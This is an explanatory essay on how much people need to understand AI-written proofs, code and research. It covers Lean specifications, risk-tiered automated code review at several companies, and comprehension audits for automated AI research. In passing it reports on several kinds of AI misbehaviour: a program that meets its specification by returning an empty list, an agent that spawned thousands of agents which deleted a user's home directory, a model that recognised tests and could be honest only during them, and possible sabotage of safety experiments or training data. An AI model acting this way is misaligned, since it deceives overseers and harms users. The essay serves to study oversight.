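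Checking a proof in Lean and having experts read it is better than doing either alone, because Lean finds gaps that a tired reader would miss and a reader can notice that a definition is wrong. But reading takes experts' time, so it is limited by review capacity, just as reading code is. People will probably do it for the results they care about most, and not for many of the other AI-written papers.

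### A sorting program that loses everything

The same approach works for software. The checker verifies a theorem about what a program does, and the theorem's statement is the program's specification.

Suppose the shop asks an agent for a program that sorts a list of numbers from smallest to largest, with a proof that the output is always in order. The agent submits this:

```python
def sort(items):
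    return []
```

An empty list is in order, because it contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The proof is valid and the program is useless. The shop could add conditions until no useless program can meet them:

| The output must be in order and... | A useless program could... | Output for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing more) | return an empty list | empty |
| have as many items as the input | return only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
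| also contain the same values as the input | repeat the wrong value | 1, 1, 3 |
| contain each value exactly as often as the input | do nothing wrong | 1, 3, 3 |

With the last condition, the specification in Lean is short:

```lean
theorem sort_correct (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs
```

The first half of the second line means that every number in the output is less than or equal to those after it. The second half, joined to the first by the symbol for "and", means that the output is a rearrangement of the input. The shop's reviewer has to understand this much. She also has to understand that `Nat` covers only whole numbers from zero up, so the theorem doesn't apply to a list of refunds she records as negative amounts. She doesn't have to read the sorting program, even if it is 10,000 lines long and works in a way nobody has seen before.

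For a list of numbers, only one output meets the specification, so the agent can't choose the result. If the shop sorts orders by date instead, two orders from the same day can come out in either order, and the agent decides which comes first. The specification also doesn't require the program to be fast. A program that tries every possible arrangement until it finds one in order would meet it, but for 20 numbers it might have to try about 2.4 billion billion arrangements.

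### What AI-written proofs cover in real programs

According to slides from Lean's developers (2026), a general-purpose AI has converted zlib, a widely used data compression program, into Lean and proved that compressing any data and then decompressing the result gives back the original, provided the original is within a size limit you set. This rules out a class of errors that could corrupt people's files. But a program that left the data unchanged would meet this specification too. The theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, or other programs to be able to read it. The AI's version also passed zlib's ordinary test suite, which is better evidence on those points.

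Con-leche, the proof checker that Claude wrote, is a stronger example because its specification covers the main thing people want from a proof checker. It also needs about 31% fewer instructions than Lean's official kernel to check Lean's main mathematical library, so proving it correct did not require making it slower than the official kernel. However, a proof about source code doesn't cover the software that turns it into a running program. To reduce the risk of an error there, the developers had an AI translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same checking procedure.

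A verified program can still fail because of faults outside the proof. When someone looked for bugs in a program that Lean had verified, they found no errors in the proved code but two bugs elsewhere. One let an attacker make the program stop working, which no specification had ruled out, and the other was in the software that Lean programs rely on when they run.

A specification can still be worth writing even if the program doesn't meet it. The shop might require that `charge` return True only if the bank has taken the money and False only if it has not. An agent could not prove this for the function the programmer submitted, which also returns False when all three replies get lost. The agent also could not fix the function using only those two answers, unless it let the function wait forever, because there is no way to tell what the bank did without a reply. The shop would learn that it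 needs a third answer, "unknown", and a plan for what to tell the customer. The proof would still depend on the bank charging only once per key, which Lean can't check.

A commenter on John D. Cook's blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) notes that formal verification can establish that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is right, so people still have to judge that. The commenter adds that easier proofs help with this too, since people can try out a specification and revise it. This seems right for sorting, compression and payments, where people can say exactly what they want once they have thought about it. Easier proofs help much less in deciding whether thirty seconds is a reasonable time to keep a customer waiting, whether an error message is clear, or whether the next programmer will be able to change the code.

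### If understanding is the purpose

Many mathematicians object that a proof nobody understands misses the point of mathematics. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject, declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI companies harm the field by using its famous problems as benchmarks. They accept that AI can solve major problems but regard a solution as only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. The conference rules that require authors to explain their papers come from a similar concern.

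The objection is older than AI-written proofs. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by discussing its proof, simplifying it and using it in other work. They thought proofs about programs would never earn the same trust, because they would be too long and dull for anyone to do this. Software can now check such proofs, however long and dull they are. They also doubted that anyone would ever write out most theorems in full formal detail, but that doubt now looks weaker, since Lean's main library contains nearly 300,000 theorems. Their argument still applies to specifications and definitions, which people do need to discuss and which, in Axiom's case, perhaps nobody has read carefully.

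In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the Fields medallist William Thurston discussed mathematicians' objections to a computer-assisted proof that four colours are enough for any map. He thought they wanted to know why the result was true, and that few of them doubted it. Thurston also described how, early in his career, he quickly proved a series of theorems in one area of geometry and, without meaning to, drove other people out of it. He thought they left because his papers were hard for outsiders to learn from and colleagues were telling students that he was "cleaning out" the subject, not because it had run out of interesting questions. Publishing 722 papers in a day could have the same effect on several fields.

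Hales instead values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability as a support for science and civilisation. On this view, people can use a correct result now and understand it later. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that later researchers can reuse anything in Lean's library indefinitely. Knowing the answer can also make understanding easier. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher whose open problem an AI had solved writes that the proof was so unintuitive that finding a new one seemed easier than following it. The researcher adds that it helped to know which way the answer went.

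A proof that is accepted now will be understood later only if someone has the time and a reason to do the work. Researchers who get credit for new theorems have little reason to spend a year explaining one that a machine has already proved. After the October release, OpenAI promised $5 million to a Simons Foundation initiative that helps mathematicians examine, understand and build on results from AI. Gasarch cites press reports that producing the released results cost about $15 million. The $5 million should help, but there is a greater shortage of mathematicians trained to read such proofs than of money.

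Mathematicians can wait to understand a proof because the theorem stays true in the meantime. Waiting is riskier for the shop, since its bank may change how it handles repeated requests. The proof about `charge` would still hold for the bank's old behaviour, and Lean would still accept it while customers paid twice. An agent could write a new function and a new proof within the hour, but only after somebody had realised which assumption was out of date.

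## Can low-risk changes be accepted with no human reader?

Nobody would write a proof for a change that corrects a spelling mistake on a shop's returns page, and few people would question its author. Many companies now use risk-tiered review, in which the estimated risk of a change determines how many people, if any, must examine it. In the lowest tier, companies don't require anyone to understand the change, and they hope reviewers will spend the time saved on changes where understanding matters more.

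Some of that time did little good anyway. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that people at the web-hosting company had approved over half of the pull requests in one of its main codebases without leaving a comment. They had rubber-stamped 18% in under five minutes.

### How Meta's RADAR accepts a change

Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) has accepted several hundred thousand changes without waiting for a human reviewer. Adams and colleagues describe it as a series of filters. A change that fails any of them goes to a person.

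Suppose one of Meta's agents proposes deleting a 15-line function that calculated discounts for a promotion that ended last year. RADAR first sorts changes by source. This one comes from a runbook, which gives an agent prewritten instructions for one kind of job, such as removing unused code.

Next, RADAR applies its eligibility rules. A runbook qualifies only if its changes have caused no production incidents (failures in the live service) in the past 60 days and people have rarely reverted or rejected them. It must also have produced enough changes for that record to be meaningful. Each runbook has a daily limit, of up to 2,000 changes for one with a good safety record. A person must always review some code, including open-source code and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on financial reporting.

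A model that Meta trained to predict production incidents then scores the change for risk. The change typically has to be among the safest 50% of changes if its runbook is trusted, or the safest 20% if the runbook is less established. Each part of the company can set its own threshold, and one part has in effect switched this filter off for changes made by bots.

After that, an AI reviewer reads the code. It looks for safe kinds of edit, such as removing dead code or adding tests, and for risks, such as logic errors, security holes and large restructurings. It can accept the change only if every edit is of a safe kind and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Deleting the function should pass easily. If the automated checks also pass, the change enters the main copy after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

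Suppose a programmer at Meta submits something like the shop's 1,200-line payment fix. RADAR treats it as her work, even if an agent helped write it, and checks that she has a suitable job and that someone is on call to handle failures. By default, a person's change must be among the safest 5%, and a new way of retrying payments is unlikely to be. Even if its risk score were low, the AI reviewer should notice the large restructuring and refer the change to a person. If the change passed every filter, she could merge it at once and have a colleague review it later. If it also met stricter criteria, she could skip the later review.

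RADAR skips the risk score and the AI reviewer for changes made by a fixed script that engineers have approved, such as one that renames a function wherever it appears. This is compatible with an understanding requirement, because a person who understands the script knows what it will do, even to ten thousand files. A runbook doesn't offer the same assurance, because an agent may follow the same instructions differently each time.

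To know what the AI reviewer's "8 out of 10" means, Meta would have to check how often changes with that rating turn out to be harmful, and Adams and colleagues don't report this. The rating doesn't mean that the reviewer is right 80% of the time.

### What Meta's figures show

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes, and 331,720 of them (62%) entered the main copy through it. Their revert rate (the share of accepted changes that someone later undoes) was a third of the rate for other changes, and their rate of production incidents was a fiftieth.

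Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, so a change had to be in the safest half rather than the safest quarter. The approval rate afterwards was 60.31%. Adams and colleagues conclude that Meta got more approvals without losing safety, but they don't give the earlier approval rate or separate failure rates for the two periods. The figures of a third and a fiftieth cover all the changes together. The failure rate for changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles would be more informative, because the average could easily hide an increase in failures among them.

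The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%". This can't be literally true, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. Perhaps human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, in which case the reduction was about 77%. The other speed figure, a 35% reduction in the median time changes spend in review, doesn't have this problem.

### Safe changes fail less often whoever reviews them

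RADAR picks out changes that are unlikely to fail, so they would fail less often than other changes even if its review added nothing. The invented figures below show how misleading the comparison can be:

| Kind of change | Incidents per 10,000 with human review | Incidents per 10,000 with automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 1 | 2 |
| High-risk | 100 | (always goes to a person) |

A company that let the automated system handle all its low-risk changes would see two incidents per 10,000 of those changes and 100 per 10,000 of the rest. The first rate is a fiftieth of the second, the same ratio as Meta's, even though automated review has doubled the number of incidents among the changes it handles.

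Meta's risk score may be accurate enough to produce much of this gap. In an example from Adams and colleagues, it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents about 13 times as often as the others. RADAR is usually stricter than this, and also excludes sensitive code and runbooks with a bad record.

The rates may also understate the risk of accepted changes, because they seem to be shares of all 535,290 reviewed changes, of which RADAR accepted only 62%. If the remaining 38% never entered the main copy, nobody could have reverted them, and the revert rate per accepted change would be slightly over half the rate for non-RADAR changes instead of a third.

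According to a footnote to the incident figure, experts examined the incidents and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This presumably means they thought a human reviewer would have missed every one. That is some evidence that Meta lost little by leaving people out, but it depends on guesses about what a reviewer would have noticed. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random and that the comparison doesn't establish cause.

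Meta could test whether human review prevents failures by taking changes that RADAR is ready to accept and sending a random half of them to a person as well. Both groups would be equally risky at the start, so any large difference in failures would come from the human review. The reviewers would need enough time to understand the changes, or the experiment would only compare RADAR with rubber-stamping.

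The experiment would have to be large because incidents are rare. With the invented rates in the table, Meta would need about 235,000 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day. At that pace, Meta could finish in about a month, but people would have to review 235,000 changes that are now accepted without human review. A smaller experiment could measure reverts, which are probably more common than incidents, and would still be better evidence than the current comparison.

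### Vercel's closer comparison

Vercel has published a fairer comparison. At Vercel, an AI classifier labels each pull request as high or low risk. Changes to payments, authentication and infrastructure count as high-risk and need a person's approval. An agent can approve low-risk changes, but authors may still ask a colleague to review them.

At Vercel, authors skipped human review for 671 low-risk changes, and none were reverted. They had a colleague review another 513, and two of those were reverted. This comparison is more reassuring than Meta's ratio because both groups were low-risk. But authors probably asked for reviews when they felt unsure, which would make the reviewed group riskier. There were also only two reverts, and both would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time even if review made no difference. Vercel calculates that the true revert rate for unreviewed changes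 could be as high as 0.6%, above the 0.39% it observed with review.

The policy may also have improved reviews of risky changes. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. But sending the right changes to people evidently didn't guarantee careful review. The share of high-risk changes that people rubber-stamped only fell from 12.4% to 11.9%, and the only rollback linked to an incident during the trial involved a change that the classifier had correctly labelled high-risk and a person had approved.

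These figures might not reveal one weakness of the classifier, which labels a change low-risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the text. This works for a dangerous line that somebody added, but it can miss an omission, such as the lack of an answer for "unknown" in the shop's `charge` function. Vercel would send that function to a person because it handles payments, but similar omissions can occur in code that looks harmless.

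Intercom, which makes customer-service software, has published a more dramatic but less useful comparison. *AI is approving our pull requests* gives revert rates for server code of 0.53% when AI wrote it and 5.39% when people did. These figures compare who wrote the code, not who approved it, and people may have kept the harder work for themselves. Intercom also ran a pilot in which AI approved just over 100 changes, and none were reverted. But even if the true revert rate were 0.53%, there would be about a 59% chance of seeing no reverts in a hundred changes.

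Intercom's AI reviewer does not approve large changes, so the changes it approves are another selected sample, and their revert rate is a worse measure of the reviewer's skill. The policy is probably still good, because it gives authors a reason to submit smaller changes, which are easier to check and undo.

### How the Claude Code team reviews changes

The Claude Code team uses tiers for its whole codebase, about 90% of which Claude writes. Wang gives its goal as having most pull requests merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without more reverts or incidents. As of October 2026, a change goes through these steps:

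1. Before the author opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the code in a fresh session.
2. On every pull request, automated tests must pass. Some agents look for bugs while others vote on each finding, and a separate AI review looks for security problems. Unresolved findings block the change.
3. A classifier decides whether the change needs approval from no person, one person or two.
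4. The automated checks run again on the latest main copy with the change applied.
5. Anthropic's employees use the new version before other people do. It then goes to users on the "latest" release, and later to those on the "stable" release.
6. The author and an engineer on call watch for problems and can quickly undo the change.

Some code always needs a human reviewer. paddo lists billing, the program that installs updates, and the files that control automated tests, and says that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. In July, Willison reported that the team still reviewed critical changes by hand and increasingly relied on automated review for the product's "outer layers".

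The team also tests its AI reviewer. According to paddo, every past incident becomes a test case, and the team drops any change to the reviewer that doesn't raise its score. The tests directly measure whether the reviewer would catch the faults behind those incidents. They don't cover kinds of fault that have never caused an incident, or show whether several copies of Claude share a blind spot.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that people had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is decent evidence that less human reading does not soon lead to a large increase in visible failures. But if the number of changes exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes in total, and that total affects users more than the percentage does.

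The review process may not have caused the improvement. Several other things could have lowered the reverted share:

- Newer models may have written better code.
- Authors may have split their work into smaller changes, which spreads the same number of faults over more pull requests.
- Easy changes may have become a larger part of the total.
- The team may have dealt with more faults by switching a feature off or adding a fix, neither of which counts as a revert.
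- People had less time to find faults in September's changes than in June's, because the team published its figures in mid-October.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these results. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that in November the company launched agents that review customers' pull requests. The team could separate the effect of review from the other possible causes by randomly sending some changes from its lowest tier to a human reviewer, as in the experiment suggested for Meta.

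### When undoing a change can replace understanding it

Wang explains that the team had machines do most of the reading and put a lot of effort into making mistakes easy to undo. If the shop changes the colour of a button and customers stop clicking on it, somebody can restore the old colour in a minute. Spending an hour studying the change first would cost the shop more than the mistake. Being able to undo a change can therefore limit damage without anyone understanding the change beforehand, but only if someone notices the problem soon, the damage until then is small, and undoing the change puts things right.

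A common way to make code reversible is to put it behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without another change to the code. The shop could put its new payment function behind a flag and start with 5% of customers. Suppose the shop takes 10,000 orders a day, all three of the bank's replies get lost for one order in 1,000, and half of the affected customers order again. Five customers a day would pay twice if the function were on for everyone, compared with one customer every four days if it were on for 5%.

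If nobody complains until a customer reads a card statement a month later, seven or eight people will have paid twice instead of 150. The staged release will have prevented most of the harm without helping anyone find the fault. A two-day trial on 5% of customers would probably include no double payments, and the shop might then release the function to everyone. A reviewer who understood the function could have found the fault before anybody paid twice.

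After turning off the flag, the shop would still have to find and refund the customers who paid twice. A rollback restores the old code, but it doesn't recall emails, recover deleted data, or make leaked information private again.

Some companies take this into account when they decide which changes AI may approve. Stark writes that Ona, a software vendor, requires a person to review every database migration. A migration changes how a database stores its records, and restoring the old code may not restore the old records. Ona also requires a person to review changes to monitoring and audit logs. This is sensible because a faulty change to monitoring could prevent people from noticing the next fault.

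Reverting a change can't undo some kinds of harm, so preventing them requires limits on what the agent can do. One person interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* recalled an agent that started several thousand other agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. In that study's survey of people who build coding agents, 80.8% thought it was effective to enforce high-risk limits outside the agent's instructions, for example by restricting its access or requiring a person's permission.

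Osmani suggests in *Agentic Code Review* that the need for review also depends on how long the code will be in use and how many people must understand it. A risk score that predicts incidents doesn't measure either. A temporary page for a weekend sale might get a higher risk score than a tidy reorganisation of the shop's order system, but programmers may have to work with that system for ten years.

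### Failures that incidents and reverts don't record

Code can slowly become harder to work with even if no single change causes an incident. One developer in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* complained that agents write extremely long functions and keep adding conditions to them instead of changing the structure. Another found the same 1,000 lines in two places, next to a function that nothing used. Agents had left the old version behind, so readers had to understand both.

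RADAR's filters might not stop this, because each addition could be small, pass every test and belong to a safe kind of edit. A hundred such changes could make the next repair take two days instead of two hours, with no single change to revert. The revert rate might even fall as the code gets worse, because a change is hard to remove once many others depend on it.

Other faults go unnoticed for months or years. A security hole causes no incident until someone exploits it, and a program that rounds every refund down by a penny may never produce a complaint. With fewer human readers, people may find fewer of these faults, which would make the revert rate look better. Adams and colleagues also note that engineers sometimes fix a fault without declaring an incident, and that some reverts are only precautions.

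A company could measure some of this by having people look closely at a random sample of accepted changes, including ones that seem to work. It could also measure, every few months, how long programmers take to make the same kind of small change. Both measures are less convenient than the revert rate, but they could detect problems before the code fails.

### Does anyone need to understand the whole program?

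The headline of InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) attributes a stronger claim to Anthropic than the article's summary does. According to the summary, the Claude Code team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code.

The claim that "nobody needs a mental model" is reasonable if it means that no individual has to know everything about a program. Hardly anyone has ever known all of a large program, and teams have managed because different people knew different parts. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) also argues that a gap in one person's knowledge isn't necessarily a problem if a colleague can fill it. It becomes a problem when nobody can. The evidence on comprehension debt counts against the stronger claim that whole parts of a program can go without anybody who understands them.

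Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and discussions by practitioners. They found that gaps in understanding can build up unnoticed while code works and passes its tests, and become apparent when someone has to change or explain it. Practitioners reported that code was harder to maintain and debug, and that knowledge was scattered across the team. The researchers searched for terms such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so they mostly found people who were already worried. Their review is good evidence of what can go wrong, but it doesn't show how often it does.

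The more detailed interviews in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* cover 20 people from 12 organisations, all of whom help to build coding agents. One said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000 and that people had "started to give up" on reading them. Another described moving on as soon as the code worked and later finding "no way to begin" restructuring it. A third knew of a "landmine" in AI-generated code but felt unable to stop and remove it. These people have good reasons to think well of coding agents, which makes their complaints more convincing.

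The same study surveyed 80 builders of coding agents about possible remedies. Only 53.9% thought handing maintenance back to the AI would be effective, while 67.1% favoured keeping the specifications and tests so that an agent could rewrite the program when needed. One interviewee compared the situation to the arrival of compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions. Programmers once checked those instructions by hand but eventually stopped.

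An agent differs from a compiler because it often starts from a few sentences in English and has to decide the rest, while a compiler starts from source code that specifies precisely what the program should do. If the shop regenerated its payment system from a request to prevent double charges, the new version might wait ten seconds before retrying instead of thirty. To get the same behaviour, somebody would have to know that the wait mattered and write it down.

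In a tier with no human approver, the author may be the only person in a position to understand a change, and authors learn less when an agent does most of the work. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, participants who relied heavily on the chat model and engaged little with the task understood their code significantly less well. The researchers also cite a study by Balepur and colleagues of 54 students who built a website, in which those who used a coding agent did substantially worse on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

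Skipping review can also leave colleagues knowing less about one another's work. The programmer Armin Ronacher, quoted by Willison, recalls that anyone who wanted to change a colleague's code usually had to read it and ask questions. Much of this was slow and wasteful, but some of it helped people reach a shared understanding of the program. At Vercel, people still chose to review 43% of low-risk changes, partly to collaborate and share knowledge, although 70% of those changes received no comments.

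Adams and colleagues think that Meta currently loses little knowledge this way, because the changes RADAR reviews differ from those people usually review. They warn that this may change as RADAR covers more of the code. A reviewer learns very little from seeing an unused function deleted, but if a company keeps relaxing its threshold, its employees will eventually stop reading changes they would have learned from.

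### Teams with no human review

Some teams have dropped human review altogether. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, describes the "software factory", in which nobody writes or reviews the code and the team relies on automated checks. A rule against human review is meant to push the team to build checks that work without people, which it has less reason to do if people are always available to catch faults.

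A team at OpenAI has worked in a similar way. Engineered Intelligence's *The Greenfield Privilege* discusses a talk by Ryan Lopopolo of OpenAI. The talk's title refers to a million lines of code, a billion tokens a day and "0% human code or review". Agents write and merge the changes, and people look at the code afterwards, if at all.

These numbers measure how much the team produces, not how well the product works. No company that forbids human review appears to have published its incident rate, its repair costs or any evidence of how its code has aged. The OpenAI example shows that a team can produce a large program this way, but it is still unknown whether the team can maintain it for years at a reasonable cost.

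Engineered Intelligence objects that calls to abolish review come mainly from companies selling a replacement and from teams starting new projects where nobody is teaching. Cate points out that most teams aren't building from scratch, and compares them to self-driving cars that share the road with human drivers. A new project can have thorough tests from the first day and few customers to harm. The shop has years of old code, some of which probably depends on undocumented behavior in the bank's system. Before it could run payments as a software factory, it would need a test for the case where the bank takes the money and never replies, and someone would have to know enough about payments to think of that case.

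## Should human understanding limit how fast AI research is handed to AI?

An online shop can survive having a payment system that nobody fully understands, though it may have to issue some refunds and repairs may be slow. The risk is more serious at a company whose AI systems help build their successors, because a fault in how the company trains or tests one model can carry over into the next. There, the main reason to require people to understand AI work may be that it limits how much they delegate to AI.

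AI companies already delegate much of their research to AI. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised it, corrected its course and approved the results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that a person can do all three without understanding the work.

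### A minimum standard of understanding

In 2024 a group of scientists from several countries called for a red line against AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tries to turn this into advice for companies, based on a two-day workshop with 20 participants. Its first recommendation is that developers "should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details" of how each system is "trained, tested, and assured to be safe, even as these processes become automated". These details include the training process, the design of safety measures and the experiments that evaluate risk.

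Companies should meet this standard by the time AI agents automate most of their research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define that as the point where a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. Anthropic has probably passed that point, since its engineers ship about eight times as much code as they did before 2026, although their productivity has risen less than the amount of code.

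The recommendation is mainly meant to prevent sabotage. An agent whose goals differ from the company's might falsify the results of a safety experiment, or hide harmful material in training data it writes for the next model. A person who understands the experiment or the data might notice.

Clymer and colleagues don't define adequate human approval, writing that the criteria for it "remain unclear". The closest they come is saying that developers should fully understand how they develop their models, not just know the facts. They also say developers shouldn't rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. This standard is demanding, because a company that has Claude check Claude's safety experiments would first have to justify doing so.

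However, the recommendation doesn't specify who has to understand the details, how to test their understanding, or what should happen if nobody understands them. "Developers" here means companies, so one employee might understand the training data and another the risk tests, while neither could say whether the tests would detect a fault in the data. The recommendation also isn't binding, and its thresholds are "communication tools, not triggers for action".

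### How much output people would have to supervise

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, imagines automated research done by 10,000 agents that each write 1,000 tokens a second around the clock, or about a trillion tokens a day in total. If 1,000 researchers each read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, they would get through roughly 100 million words a day between them. The agents would therefore write about 10,000 times as much as the researchers could read.

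The calculation is easier to follow for one researcher with ten agents. The agents write 10,000 tokens a second. The researcher reads about four words a second, but only for 40 of the 168 hours in a week, an average of about one word a second. Lermen assumes that the number of agents grows with the world's AI computing power, which has doubled every seven months since 2022. After four years of that growth, the agents would be writing about a million times as much as the researcher could read.

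Several of these assumptions make the estimate too high. The chip maker Nvidia reported the speed of 1,000 tokens a second for a particular model, and Lermen counts each token as a whole word. The agents would also need enough computing power to run their experiments without long waits. Most importantly, the estimate covers everything the agents write, including ideas they abandon. If the researchers needed to read only one token in 10,000, they could just about keep up, though they would have no time for anything else.

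The estimate describes a possible future rather than current practice. Anthropic's figure for its engineers and researchers is 424 hours of reading for each week of agent output, about ten times a working week. Even so, it is hard to see how reading could be the main form of supervision in either case. Lermen expects people to depend on AI-written summaries. At a ratio of 10,000 to one, a 500-word summary would represent five million words, and its reader would have to trust the system that chose what to leave out.

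### What people would still have to justify

People may not need to understand most of this output. Suppose a company asks its agents to find a training method that makes models more honest. The agents try 10,000 methods, and the staff adopt the one that scores highest on 1,000 test questions. The staff designed the test and can read the scores, so it may seem that they don't have to understand the winning method.

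But a method that teaches a model to recognise tests, and to be honest only during them, would also score well. This is a realistic worry. According to Lermen, when Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs in 29% of transcripts that the model had recognised it was being tested. The model's output mentioned this in only about 1%.

Somebody therefore has to explain why a high score on these questions means that the model will be honest elsewhere, even after agents have searched through 10,000 methods to find one that scores high. The explanation has to cover how the agents search, what the test measures and how the staff choose a winner. People designed this process, so it needs as much justification as a training method they had invented themselves. The staff still have to show that the result is safe, even though the agents found the method for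 them.

The agents could also write the justification for people to check. This might let the company use methods that no person would have thought of. But the staff would have to judge unfamiliar arguments from a system that may be good at persuading them, and they should decide beforehand what evidence they would accept. Evidence of danger can mislead as well. If an agent searches long enough, it may find a strange prompt that makes a well-behaved model misbehave, and the staff would have to work out whether a similar prompt could come up in ordinary use.

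Some results are much easier to justify than others. If agents claim to have made training 10% faster, the staff can time a training run. To justify a claim about safety, people would have to understand the tests and the argument for trusting them, which is far less material than a trillion tokens a day. This is similar to reading a specification instead of a proof, except that nobody knows how to write an exact specification of honesty.

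### Why a brake might be useful

As with code, a requirement that people understand AI's work gets stricter as AI output grows, without anyone having to notice the growth and pass a new rule.

In Lermen's simple model of automated research, an AI's research ability *C* improves at a rate proportional to *C* itself, so d*C*/d*t* = *kC* and ability grows exponentially. Suppose people can understand only enough research each year to support an improvement of *m*. Under a strict understanding requirement, d*C*/d*t* is then the smaller of *kC* and *m*, so ability grows linearly once *kC* exceeds *m*. If ability would otherwise double every year and people are already at their limit, it would reach about 3.8 times its starting level after four years, instead of 16 times. The weak point is the assumption that *m* stays fixed, since a single idea that is easy to understand can bring a large improvement.

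Understanding also helps people fix things when they go wrong. Suppose the agents remove 3% of the training data because the next model gets better test scores without it, and those documents happen to be the ones that taught the model to express uncertainty. If the new model starts to state guesses as facts, someone who understood the change will know what to put back. Without that person, the staff could go back to the old model, but they would lose every other improvement and wouldn't know which change to avoid next time. One remark is limited evidence, but an Anthropic employee quoted by Bodkin and colleagues describes this problem well: "there are days where everything breaks and I don't understand why".

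Another advantage is that an understanding requirement can apply from the start, so people don't have to predict when AI will become dangerous. Under many safety policies, a company must act once tests reveal a dangerous ability, but tests reveal only the abilities that somebody thought to look for. Bodkin and colleagues cite interviews in which AI researchers doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for automated AI research. An understanding requirement still involves some prediction, because someone has to decide which details are "safety-critical", which means judging where the danger will come from.

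### What the brake costs and what it misses

A voluntary limit slows careful companies but not their competitors. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. If one company uses only the research that its staff understand and a rival uses all of its research, the rival may soon have the stronger model, built with less care. This is a good reason not to rely on one company's restraint, but a much weaker objection to a rule that applies to all of them. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a rule.

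A company under this pressure may also keep the rule but stop enforcing it. Bodkin and colleagues studied public AI projects from 224 organisations and found signs that reviewers were paying less attention. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024. Over the same period, people's comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the original rate for changes without detectable AI use, and to 36% for changes with it. People still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use, the same share as before, so that share alone would not reveal the drop in comments.

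Reviewers may write fewer comments per line because AI tools and clearer descriptions leave them with less to comment on, so the drop doesn't prove that they understand less. The projects are also public, and companies may review their most important private work more carefully.

The brake would slow safety research along with everything else. If agents found a better way to detect deception in a model, the company would have to wait for its staff to understand it before using it, while a rival's models kept improving. Lermen's partial reply is that automation probably speeds up capabilities research (work that makes models more able) more than safety research. A computer can score whether a model writes better code, but people still disagree about what a safe model would be like. If Lermen is right, the brake would slow capabilities research more than safety research, which people would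 have to study closely in any case. Lermen argues for this difference but has not measured it. Exempting safety research would be difficult, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful.

The hardest objection to answer is that there is no particular reason why the speed at which people understand research should be safe. A company could hire twice as many researchers and go twice as fast without reducing the danger. Its staff might understand a ten-line change within an hour even though it makes the next model far more capable, while a harmless reorganisation of 50,000 lines waits for weeks. And because the rule only limits how much the company changes its methods, the company could still get a much more powerful model by using more chips with a training method its staff understand completely.

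A supporter of the brake can reply that it only has to prevent a company from moving so fast that nobody there knows what has changed, not find the ideal speed. This is a sensible aim, and it supports something like Clymer and colleagues' proposal, which covers safety-critical details rather than every line of code. But it doesn't justify relying on the brake alone to protect against dangerous models.

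### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would supply much of what Clymer and colleagues leave open. Independent auditors with access to a company's internal work would choose an important piece of research, such as a change in how the company trains its models. After studying it, they would question the staff responsible at short notice, for up to about 90 minutes. The staff could use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions.

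For each important aspect of the work, at least one person present would have to give an adequate explanation. Bodkin and colleagues don't ask for one named person who understands everything, because AI research is too collaborative. They also don't expect anyone to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the industry already knows. If the staff couldn't explain the work adequately, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it until they understood it. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases.

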